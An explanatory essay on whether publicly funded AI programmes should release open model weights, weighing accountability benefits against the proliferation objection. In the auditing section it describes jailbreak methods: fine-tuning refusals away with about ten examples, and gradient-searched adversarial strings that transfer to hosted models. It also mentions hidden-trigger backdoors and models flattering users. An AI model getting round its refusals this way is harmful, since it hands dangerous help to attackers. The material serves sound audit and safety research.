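# Open Weights in Public-Interest AI and the Proliferation Objection

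## Open weights, public AI and the disagreement between them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and alter. Public AI is AI with public access, public purposes and public accountability, usually with some public funding. Many advocates of public AI want its models to have open weights. They argue that taxpayers who fund a model should be able to inspect it, build on it and hold its makers to account, and that they need the weights to do so. Some safety researchers object that anyone can download the weights, including people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that nobody can take the weights back once they are released. They call this spread of capability "proliferation", a term from arms control.

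The wider debate over open weights developed in 2023, mostly around companies' models. That September, Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published an evaluation of the risks of releasing highly capable models. A month later Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, issued a joint statement on AI safety and openness. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) cites the evaluation as a case for restricting access and the statement as a defence of openness. The paper came out of a meeting that Mozilla co-hosted, and it leans towards openness.

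### What weights are, and what a person can do with them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. It then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that the model multiplies by. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the parameters that "represent a model's knowledge", which is fair, though people can't read that knowledge directly from the file.

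Training sets their values. The developer starts from random numbers, shows the model text, and scores each prediction with a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Each weight w then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

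Here η sets the step size. After the model has trained on trillions of tokens, the developer has a file of weights that predicts text well, and much of the model's apparent skill comes with that ability.

Running the model means loading the file into the memory of one or more processors, feeding in a prompt, picking a next token, adding it to the text and repeating. This needs no connection to the developer, but it does need hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one of the largest open-weight models, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too large to run on a home computer. Mozilla suggests using 64 or more specialised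 processors for the previous version, Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who have a copy of such a model therefore cannot run it themselves.

That limit is less strict than it sounds, because companies other than the developer run open-weight models for a fee, so users can rent access to models too large for their own hardware. Smaller models also exist. Tom's Hardware mentions Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, a version of which fits on a single data-centre processor. The limit applies equally to a university that wants to audit a model and to a criminal who wants to misuse it.

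Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. Because it starts from the finished model instead of random numbers, a few thousand examples can be enough to change how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes written in its own style. Someone else might fine-tune it on examples of complying with requests the original model refuses.

Low-rank adaptation, a common shortcut, further reduces the computing resources needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For example, a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. The user replaces it with W + AB, where A has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and B has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. AB is the same size as W, but the user trains only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, one for every 256 in W.

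A derivative model is one made by altering, compressing or fine-tuning a released model. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

### Hosted access, open weights and full openness

Basdevant and colleagues divide a model into three main parts: datasets, code and weights. A developer can publish or withhold each of them, which is why the OECD's article *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum. In 2023 the policy researcher Irene Solaiman proposed a scale with six steps: fully closed, staged, hosted, programming-interface, downloadable and fully open. The operator keeps the weights in both the hosted and programming-interface steps, which matters a great deal for misuse, and the term hosted access commonly covers both. Control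 differs most between three forms of access.

| Form of release | What an outsider can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send prompts and read answers on the operator's terms; sometimes fine-tune through the service | Holds the weights; can monitor, refuse, update or stop use |
| Open weights | Download and run the model privately, study its internals, fine-tune it, pass on copies | Sets licence terms, with only the law to enforce them; may withhold the training data and code |
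| Full openness | All of the above, and also search the training data, retrace the training and rebuild the model differently | Has no technical control, and free licences leave few legal limits |

Moving from hosted access to open weights shifts control from the developer to the user. Developers of hosted models have two kinds of safeguards against harmful use. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run it inside a service with filters on questions and answers, logs, and staff who can close accounts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently found users working with Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned them. CBS News notes that the company could do so partly because Claude runs on its own closed system. A downloaded model comes without the service's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York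 University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone". He is right about the service's safeguards, but refusal training stays in the weights until someone removes it, and how hard that is depends on the model.

The user gains control but also takes on duties that a hosted provider would otherwise handle or at least share. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, software updates and compliance.

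Full openness differs from open weights mainly in how much it lets people know about a model, and less in how much control it gives them. Someone with only the weights can test what a model does but has to guess at what went into it. Few developers go beyond open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe required for open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Licences can also restrict how a model is used. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute its model, but a firm selling it as a service needs a separate agreement once it bills more than 20 million dollars a year. "Open source" is therefore the wrong name for most of these models,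 though the press and the companies routinely use it.

### Public AI and a company's open release

Public AI is defined by who a model is for and who answers for it. A company publishes weights only while doing so suits it. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving the weights away, so that others could host the model, may have made practical sense. Such a company can keep its next model closed without explaining why. A public programme owes an explanation to the legislature that funds it and the people it serves, and its advocates want it to be required to release its weights.

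Public control and open weights do not always go together, however. A health ministry could offer a model as a free service to every resident, under parliamentary oversight, and never publish the weights. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence which keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. This work is plainly in the public interest, yet the licence is designed to keep the data from being open to everyone. A Swiss public consortium, by contrast, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls the Swiss release unusual.

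### Who releases what in late 2026

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Tech.eu's summary of Mozilla's September survey lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 among the leaders, with the French company Mistral further down. 凤凰网 reports that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek make most of the popular open models on Hugging Face. Moonshot has since moved ahead again by releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December this model was 93 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Two other American firms, Nvidia and Reflection, are also entering the field, with new releases covered in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.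 The newest flagships are available only as hosted services. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's round-up of vendors' announcements, lists eight from that month, including Alibaba's own Qwen4-Max, none with downloadable weights. Publicly funded models are generally less capable than any of these, and every leader that Tech.eu names comes from a company.

### The commitment and the objection as arguments

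Advocates of public AI put the case for release in many ways. Reduced to its steps, it runs like this:

1. People who pay for a model, or who live with its effects, have a claim to inspect it, reuse it and hold its makers to account.
2. Hosted access cannot meet that claim, because the operator decides what outsiders may test and can change or close the service.
3. Open weights go a long way towards meeting it, because anyone can then examine and adapt the model without asking permission.
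4. The good that release does outweighs the harm it adds.

Therefore a public AI programme should release the weights of its models.

The proliferation objection runs as follows:

1. Some models, now or soon, give substantial help to people who intend serious harm.
2. Publishing the weights gives that help to everyone, and removes the monitoring and refusals that a hosted service can apply.
3. Nobody can recall the weights after release.
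4. The people in question could not get equal help elsewhere.
5. Narrower forms of access can meet most of the public's claim.

Therefore a public AI programme should withhold the weights of any model above a certain level of dangerous capability.

Some of these premises are common ground. The OECD article accepts that independent experts can evaluate a model's risks and biases when they have its weights, and that a developer effectively loses control over how the model is used once the weights are released. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* names auditability among the reasons organisations choose open models. However, the third premise of the commitment requires at least some people to actually audit the models, not just be able to.

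The first premise of the objection is harder to settle. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is weaker evidence of danger than showing that the models provide it. The OECD article calls biological and chemical misuse of open-weight models possible but uncertain because evidence is lacking.

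People who accept that open weights add risk still disagree about what to do. Basdevant and colleagues present both the case for restricting open models and other scholars' view that a wider range of governance tools would reduce the added risk and keep the benefits. The industry was similarly divided in July 2026, when more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in an open letter not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign. Days later, according to CBS News, he wrote that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides had commercial interests. Anthropic sells hosted access to its models, Nvidia sells the processors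 that open models run on, and Google and Microsoft sell the computing capacity.

The two arguments conflict only over some models. A person can fully accept the first for a small translation model and the second for a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, because the objection's conclusion applies only above a capability limit, while the commitment, as stated, has no limit. Most of today's public models fall below any plausible limit. Companies already offer stronger models as free downloads, so the objection's fourth premise, that nobody could get equal help elsewhere, looks weak when applied to today's public models. It would look much stronger if a public programme caught up with the frontier, as many funders of such programmes hope.

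## What public AI proposals and projects promise to release

Since 2024 think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups have included openness in policy papers on public AI, and one international alliance has made it a technical standard. Some of these texts would accept a public service that anyone can use cheaply, while others require developers to publish weights, training data and code under free licences. The longest is *Public AI* (2025) by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, a white paper commissioned by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Few of the texts discuss what a programme should do with a model that turns out to be dangerous, and the white paper's wording nearly rules out an exception for such a model.

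### Proposals that do not require weights

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that campaigns for public investment in AI, defined public AI by three features. Essential AI tools should be available to everyone, free or at cost. The public should have ultimate control over how these tools develop. Lasting funding should maintain what a programme makes and keep private firms from enclosing it. A hosted service could meet all three conditions without publishing any weights. The network also distrusts "open source AI" as a goal, arguing that the phrase leaves out decisions that determine whether a technology serves the many or the few.

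Even so, the third feature leans towards release, since the surest way to stop anyone enclosing a model is to give everybody a copy. Joshua Tan of the network and three co-authors addressed weights directly in a 2025 conference paper. Elkins (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, summarises their argument that published weights are "inert" until someone pays for processors, adapts the model and builds a usable service around it. The four want public money for that service as well as for training, and want private companies to commit to openness, safety and community control.

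Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argue for public AI on grounds of defence and competition. They want government to fund, own and operate layers of the AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, datasets and models behind an AI service. They would also regulate dominant AI companies like utilities. According to Sieker and colleagues' summary, the plan includes equal treatment of customers and restrictions on foreign ownership. Public ownership of this kind would give the government the weights without obliging it to publish them, and a model built for defence agencies would be an unlikely candidate for release. Someone who fully accepts the proliferation objection could therefore still build public AI on these lines.

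Mozilla's 2024 report, also called *Public AI*, goes further towards release. Its first goal, in The Decoder's summary, is open and accessible resources at every level of AI development, from computing power and data to models and tools. Nik Marda, who co-wrote the report, told Tech Brew (2024) that Mozilla had watched the field become more concentrated and closed, while governments and non-profit laboratories were starting to build open alternatives. *Creating a public counterpoint for AI*, the Mozilla post that launched the report, argued that society cannot rely on a few companies to build everything it needs from AI. These goals apply to the whole ecosystem and do not settle how any one model should be licensed. Sieker and colleagues list three risks that Mozilla saw for public AI, none of which is the misuse of a released model: open resources without a public purpose, a lack of money,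 and too much dependence on governments.

### Openness as a condition of public money

In *The Openness Imperative*, a chapter in an October 2024 collection from the AI Now Institute, Tiwari argues that policymakers who fund AI should require open licences and public governance in return. The idea comes from software, and he cites the Free Software Foundation Europe's campaign "Public Money, Public Code". His standard is the Open Source Initiative's full definition of open-source AI. He argues that publishing the weights alone brings only some of the benefits people expect from open source.

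Tiwari concedes that openness does not guarantee responsible development or prevent harm. He proposes pairing release with audits, impact assessments and outside review, all backed by law. He also expects diverse open communities to reduce many of the risks, though not to remove them. He does not say what should happen if an audit finds a model too dangerous to publish.

The strictest terms belong to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a registry of open technology for international development. According to Digital Public Goods Alliance's *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, the category comes from a United Nations roadmap. It covers open software, data, AI systems and other materials that follow privacy law, do no harm and help attain the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The alliance judges applicants against its own standard, and in May 2025 it opened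 the registry to AI systems under new rules. Mirón Torres (2025), in *AI systems as digital public goods*, sets out what a developer must publish:

- the data used to train, validate and test the system, under a licence that conforms to the Open Definition, a standard for open content;
- the code for preparing data, training, testing and running the system, under a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved;
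- the model's architecture, also under an approved licence;
- the weights and other parameters, on terms that conform to the Open Source Definition.

Mirón Torres, the alliance's chief technology officer, acknowledges that fewer systems will qualify if all the data is required, but he favours the requirement because access to the data supports accountability, safety and public benefit. The licence terms matter just as much for the objection. Both definitions rule out licences that restrict what people may use the material for, so weights released under a licence that forbids weapons research would fail both definitions.

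Developers must also document how they considered risk, including misuse, unintended use and guardrails, and whether they acted on any harm they found. The duty to "do no harm" does not exempt dangerous models from the openness requirement. A developer who had found severe danger could hardly claim to meet the duty, so the model would stay off the registry. Withholding the weights would also disqualify it, because the alliance recognises only open systems. A programme whose funder insisted on this status therefore could not withhold a dangerous model's weights and still meet the funder's condition.

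United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a report for the Asian Development Bank, proposed describing degrees of openness instead of setting a single pass mark. It relied on the Model Openness Framework, which divides a model into 16 components and ranks releases in three tiers. It also proposed controlled access to sensitive data and minimum safeguards for deployment. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, replied for the alliance that a system either is or is not a digital public good, and must still meet the framework's most demanding tier to qualify. They admit that this excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, and the alliance is reviewing its data clause. The proposed relaxation would protect sensitive data but would not cover models whose abilities were the reason for concern.

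### The gradient of publicness

Sieker and colleagues also treat openness as essential, but they grade projects instead of passing or failing them. Gimpel, one of the four authors, is also on the alliance's team. They judge an AI project on three qualities. Public attributes mean that people can access its components, through open licences, shared technical standards and auditable processes. Public functions mean that it serves goals such as education, research or civic participation. Public control means that the public governs, funds or produces it, or at least steers those who do. They combine these qualities into a six-level "gradient of publicness", meant to show policymakers where a project stands and what would make it more public.

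| Level | The authors' example | Public attributes | Public functions | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company shares components | PyTorch, a machine-learning library that Meta opened up | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. A company runs an open platform | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public supercomputers | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear without access conditions | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
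| 4. Publicly provided components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. A whole public system on commercial computers | OLMo | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over computing |
| 6. A whole public system on public computers | ALIA | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The order does not follow any one column. Common Voice has more public control than ALIA but stands two levels lower, because it is a single component and ALIA is a whole system. Openness hardly separates the levels, since five of the six score high on it. Ownership of the training computers separates OLMo from ALIA. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, worked with Google to train OLMo on Google's computers and offer it through Google's cloud. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institution, trained ALIA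 on its own MareNostrum 5 supercomputer.

Sieker and colleagues give companies' open-weight models low overall scores. They grant that models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have strong public attributes and help others innovate, but mark them down because the companies disclose too little about their training data and because nobody is actively using the models for public goals. Downloadable weights are therefore a starting point on the gradient but never enough to reach its upper levels.

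A public model with private weights ranks lower still. On the gradient, even weak publicness requires some public functions and public attributes, defined as universal and unrestricted access to components, though there is an allowance for supercomputers. If a health ministry offered a free hosted model but withheld its weights for safety, the model would struggle to reach the bottom level, despite its strong public control and clear public function. The gradient does not account for good reasons to withhold a component.

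### Computing time in exchange for openness

Publishing a model costs much less than training one, so governments' main leverage is their control over computing power. Sieker and colleagues cite an estimate that spending on training runs has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Universities and non-profit laboratories cannot keep up, and many depend on public supercomputers or expensive commercial clouds.

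The white paper proposes "conditional computing", under which public investment in the AI stack would carry conditions wherever possible and scarce public computing time would serve public-interest goals such as openness. In practice, a government pays for a supercomputer, the body that allocates time on it gives priority to projects that agree to publish, and a laboratory that could not otherwise afford the training run gets its model on those terms. The white paper's first recommendation on computing is to give enough time to fully open projects, including those projects' accessible training data. It criticizes governments for rarely attaching such conditions and for often treating more national capacity as an end in itself. Conditions would also make the supercomputers at level 3 more public, since their public attributes are "unclear" without them.

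In an early case, the Allen Institute trained the first version of OLMo on LUMI, a European public supercomputer, and released the model in 2024 with its training data.

An allocating body can enforce a condition of this kind only before release. It can refuse computing time to a laboratory that will not publish, and it could also refuse time to one that will not first test for dangerous capabilities. The white paper's conditions cover openness and other public goals, but not that kind of testing. The white paper also calls for reciprocity, under which anyone who benefits from public AI resources makes sure that derivative products follow the same governance rules. A supercomputing centre can write that into an agreement with a laboratory, but it cannot bind people who download the finished model under an open-source licence. Such a licence may require them to share their changes but may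 not restrict what they use the model for.

### A fully open model near the frontier

Most of what these authors want built would worry few safety researchers. Sieker and colleagues recommend small models for particular fields and for neglected languages, such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and AINA for Catalan. Gimpel and Mirón Torres also favour small, local models. A Catalan language model is unlikely to come near the capability level at which the proliferation objection applies.

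The white paper's central demand is that public strategies ensure at least one fully open model always exists with capabilities approaching those of the best proprietary systems. This "capstone model" would be permanently open and democratically governed. The white paper argues that researchers cannot reproduce or properly audit models whose training data they cannot see, that smaller public models need a strong one to build on, and that private companies otherwise shape essential infrastructure without democratic oversight. It also calls for public money to pay for running the model as well as training it.

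This promise matters more to the objection than any other in these texts, because it commits the public programme to trying to nearly match the best closed models as they improve, and then to publishing the result. If a frontier model gave real help with biological weapons, a possibility that several companies could not rule out in 2025, releasing a capstone of similar ability would give everyone that help, along with the data and code for building variants.

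A capstone model that only matched the strongest open-weight model would add training data, code and a free licence, which are of little use to an attacker. A capstone model ahead of every other open model would make new abilities widely available. Raschka's estimate of how closely open weights trail the closed frontier suggests that this lead would be short if companies keep releasing open models.

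Sieker and colleagues qualify the demand in several ways. They warn against an expensive race with commercial laboratories, admit that a state-of-the-art model may soon be obsolete, and would accept a capstone from another country if it met open-source standards. They also urge policymakers to be wary of talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that equal or surpass human intelligence, and to regard AI as a "normal technology". Much of the disagreement over the capstone is about whether AI is a normal technology. Readers who expect frontier models to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies will see a publicly owned one as sensible infrastructure, while those who expect such models to give attackers serious help will object that the promise to release one is being made years before anyone knows how serious that help will be.

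### Limits the authors accept for data but not for weights

The white paper allows exceptions to openness for data and benchmarks, but not for models. It calls for training data to be open "where possible" and supports controlled access for sensitive or community-owned data. It also calls for open benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, but accepts that openness may be limited for security-related ones. Developers should make model weights, architectures and documentation universally accessible under open-source licences, for anyone to use, study, modify and pass on.

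The authors write in their closing pages that the characteristics of public AI "remain constant regardless of an AI system's architecture or capabilities". They were making the general point that public AI does not depend on one kind of model, and they probably did not have biological weapons in mind. But in the next sentence they say that public AI should be open and accessible. Together, the two sentences extend that commitment to models of any capability.

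An advocate could defend restricting data but not weights, since outsiders can still download and examine a model when only its data is restricted. But the case for restricting data has the same form as the safety researchers' case for restricting weights. Both hold that publication can harm people who never agreed to it, and that nobody can undo the harm once the material is public. An advocate who accepts this reasoning for medical records has to explain why it fails for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

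Sieker and colleagues mention the safety debate mainly to note that early discussion of open-source AI focused on its risks and that support for open models has since grown. They do call for thorough risk assessment in public AI systems and funding for open safety tools, including Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024), a policy brief on open-source AI as a digital public good, comes closer to addressing the proliferation objection. It recommends industry standards for disclosing model weights safely, which implies that some ways of disclosing them are unsafe.

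### What the projects released

Apertus, the Swiss consortium's fully open model, largely fulfils the promises and is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The Allen Institute also releases OLMo with its weights, code and training data, and uses the same licence. The white paper lists the Barcelona centre among the few groups that aim to release every component under free licences, and ALIA's weights are also under Apache 2.0.

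That licence gives anyone an irrevocable right to use, alter, sell and redistribute a model for any purpose. Public AI advocates see this as a strength, and Elkins criticises the licence for Meta's Llama models partly because Meta can revoke it. None of the three releases withholds weights on safety grounds, and the models are small enough that the developers had little reason to. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the large ALIA model has 40 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the gap gives some idea of how much more a public programme would have to spend to build a capstone.

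The research organisation TNO and its partners began building the Dutch model GPT-NL with government money. By 2025 they intended to license it to users and share part of the income with the publishers and others who supplied text, without posting the weights for anyone to download. On those terms GPT-NL would be public in its funding and purpose but would fail the alliance's standard and rank low on the white paper's gradient. TNO and its partners chose the restriction so that they could pay the people whose writing went into the model, not to prevent misuse. It would still give them a say in who receives the model, which the makers of Apertus, OLMo and ALIA gave up.

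## What open weights add to transparency and accountability

The makers of Apertus, OLMo and ALIA gave up any say over who uses their models. Advocates of public AI think the public gets a worthwhile benefit in return, because outsiders can examine the models without asking permission, and they expect this to make the makers accountable. Outsiders can run some checks that would otherwise require the developer's cooperation, but whether anyone has to answer for the results depends mostly on other things.

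The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a ministry or a company, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes much the same steps and notes that the consequences can be rewards as well as penalties. Bovens doubted that reporting to interest groups and the general public counts as full accountability, because they usually cannot impose penalties. Most people who download a model cannot penalize its developer either.

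A public programme already owes its legislature an explanation of its work, and published weights can help the legislature check whether that explanation is true. Publishing weights does not itself create a duty to explain. When Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi models, nobody gained the right to ask how the company had trained them.

### From a published file to a consequence

Suppose a national employment agency uses a publicly funded model to rank job applications, and the programme that built the model has published its weights. A university group downloads them and has the model rank thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It finds that the model ranks applications with foreign-sounding names lower. The group publishes the result, the labour ministry orders the agency to stop using the model, and the programme retrains it.

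The published weights let the group run its test without permission, but the group also needed processors, people who knew how to design the test, and money for both. The results applied to the agency's system only if the agency was using the model in roughly its published form, since a deployer can fine-tune a model, give it extra instructions or put filters around it. The ministry needed the will to act and legal power over the agency, without which the agency could have ignored the paper.

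Some laws require audits without requiring anyone to publish weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of New York City, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They add that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation, and sometimes to a remedy. Access to the model's internals matters for such explanations because methods that only vary the inputs and watch the outputs often fail to identify what caused a decision, and a language model's account of its reasons tends not to match how it reached its answer.

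### Checks that use the weights

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its gradients (how the output would shift if those numbers changed) and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the system, including its data, code, documentation and internal test results. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access but none of this outside information.

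One benefit of open weights is that a downloaded copy stays the same, while the operator of a hosted model can change it at any time. The changes can be large. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether the same set of numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They could compare the versions because OpenAI still offered both. Once an operator retires a version, outsiders cannot repeat a test on it. If a developer and a critic each have the same weights, they can settle a dispute by running the same test.

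The weights also allow a more powerful search for failures. An auditor can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more probable. The calculation is approximate because words, unlike the pixels of an image, cannot change by tiny amounts. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used this method on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and found strings of apparently meaningless characters that made it comply with harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on GPT-4 and other hosted models whose internals the team could not see. According to Casper and colleagues, people searching by hand would be very unlikely to find such strings. Auditors can therefore use one model's weights to find flaws in others, but people who want harmful answers can use the same method.

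Researchers can also study what a model represents internally. A common tool is the linear probe. The researcher runs the model on many examples, records a list of activations h for each one, and fits a simple formula to predict some property y:

y ≈ a · h + b

The researcher chooses the numbers a and b to fit some of the examples and then tests the formula on the rest. If it predicts well, the activations contain information about the property. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) ran place names through Meta's Llama 2 models and fitted probes to predict latitude and longitude. The probes roughly located places they had not been fitted on, which is evidence that the models had learned something like a map.

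Casper and colleagues suggest a use closer to auditing. An auditor might suspect that a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. Questioning the model can reveal this flattery, but no number of good answers can rule it out. If a classifier could not tell from its activations which kind of user the model was talking to, the auditor would have better evidence that the model treats them alike. That evidence would still be weak, because the activations may contain the information in a form the classifier cannot detect. Casper and colleagues also accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to scale thorough analysis to large models.

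Fine-tuning lets auditors look for abilities that a model does not show in ordinary testing. A model may refuse a request it has learned how to answer, so the auditor trains it briefly on examples of compliance and then tests it again. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this with Llama 2, whose weights they had, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. Training on as few as ten examples made both models answer many requests they had previously refused, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it cost less than 20 US cents. Auditors can therefore run this check without the weights if the operator lets them. The check is particularly important before an open release, because afterwards anyone can fine-tune the model privately.

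### Checks that need training data or code

Weights reveal very little about what a developer trained on. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to about five billion captioned images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, so he compared digital fingerprints of the listed images with those of known abuse material. He found more than 3,000 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it voluntarily, though criminal law gave it a strong reason to act, and released a cleaned version the following year. Someone with only the weights of Stable Diffusion could not have identified these images, because training spreads the influence of each image across the whole model.

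Outsiders also need the training data to check a developer's claims about what a model can do. If a benchmark's questions were in the training text, a high score may partly reflect memorization. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen companies it examined disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may need the data to judge whether a developer used copyrighted work lawfully, and that auditors can design fine-tuning tests much more efficiently with the developer's own code.

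Records of how a developer worked matter even more for accountability in Bovens's sense, which concerns the developer's conduct. An auditor can use the weights to show that a model is biased, but needs the developer's documents to show that the developer relied on an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, or saw the bias in internal tests and released the model anyway. Legislators who want a programme to justify its choices need both the weights and the documents.

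### What outsiders can learn through a hosted service

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, since it shows how a system behaves. Such audits can also lead companies to improve their systems. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru submitted 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians to hosted face-analysis services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, which classified each face as male or female. The services misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study by Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions with error rates for darker-skinned women 18 to 30 percentage points lower.

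None of these companies had published its weights. Bad publicity led to improvements without an order from a regulator. The case weakens the advocates' premise that hosted access cannot support accountability. But the audit was relatively easy, because the auditors knew what to look for and every photograph had a known correct answer. Black-box tests are much worse at finding rare failures, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a particular hidden trigger phrase appears.

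Testing through a hosted service also has the advantage of covering the whole product. If the employment agency in the earlier example adds its own instructions and filters, a group that tests only the published weights may miss a fault in the agency's system or report one that the agency has already fixed. Operators of hosted services can also see how people use their models. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, which Wan and colleagues treat as a leading example of transparency about use. A developer cannot collect this information from copies running on other people's machines.

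| Check | Ordinary hosted access | Downloaded weights | Supervised access to closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test on the same version years later | Only while the operator keeps that version | Yes | Only while the developer keeps that version |
| Search for failures with gradients, or study activations | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer provides the tools |
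| Test after fine-tuning | Only if the operator offers it | Yes | Yes, if the developer allows it |
| Search the training data | No | No | Only if the developer adds the data |
| Test a live service with its filters | Yes, from outside | No | Yes, if the developer includes the service |
| Study how people use the model | No | No | Only if the developer shares usage records |

### Openness and disclosure among AI companies

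The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best available evidence on whether companies that publish weights are also more open about other things. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about what each of thirteen companies had disclosed about its flagship model as of May 2025. The questions covered the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled the information on the other six. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores.

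Five of the companies had released the weights of their flagship models. IBM scored 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, for an average of 50. The eight companies with closed flagships averaged 35, with Writer highest at 72 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. The companies with open flagships also averaged higher on each of the three groups of questions, and their lead was widest on the resources used for training.

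Much of the open group's lead comes from IBM. Without it, the open group's average falls to 39, four points above the closed group's. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37. One of the 100 questions also awards a point for publishing the weights. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, concludes that openness "correlates with—but isn't sufficient for—transparency", and thirteen companies are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

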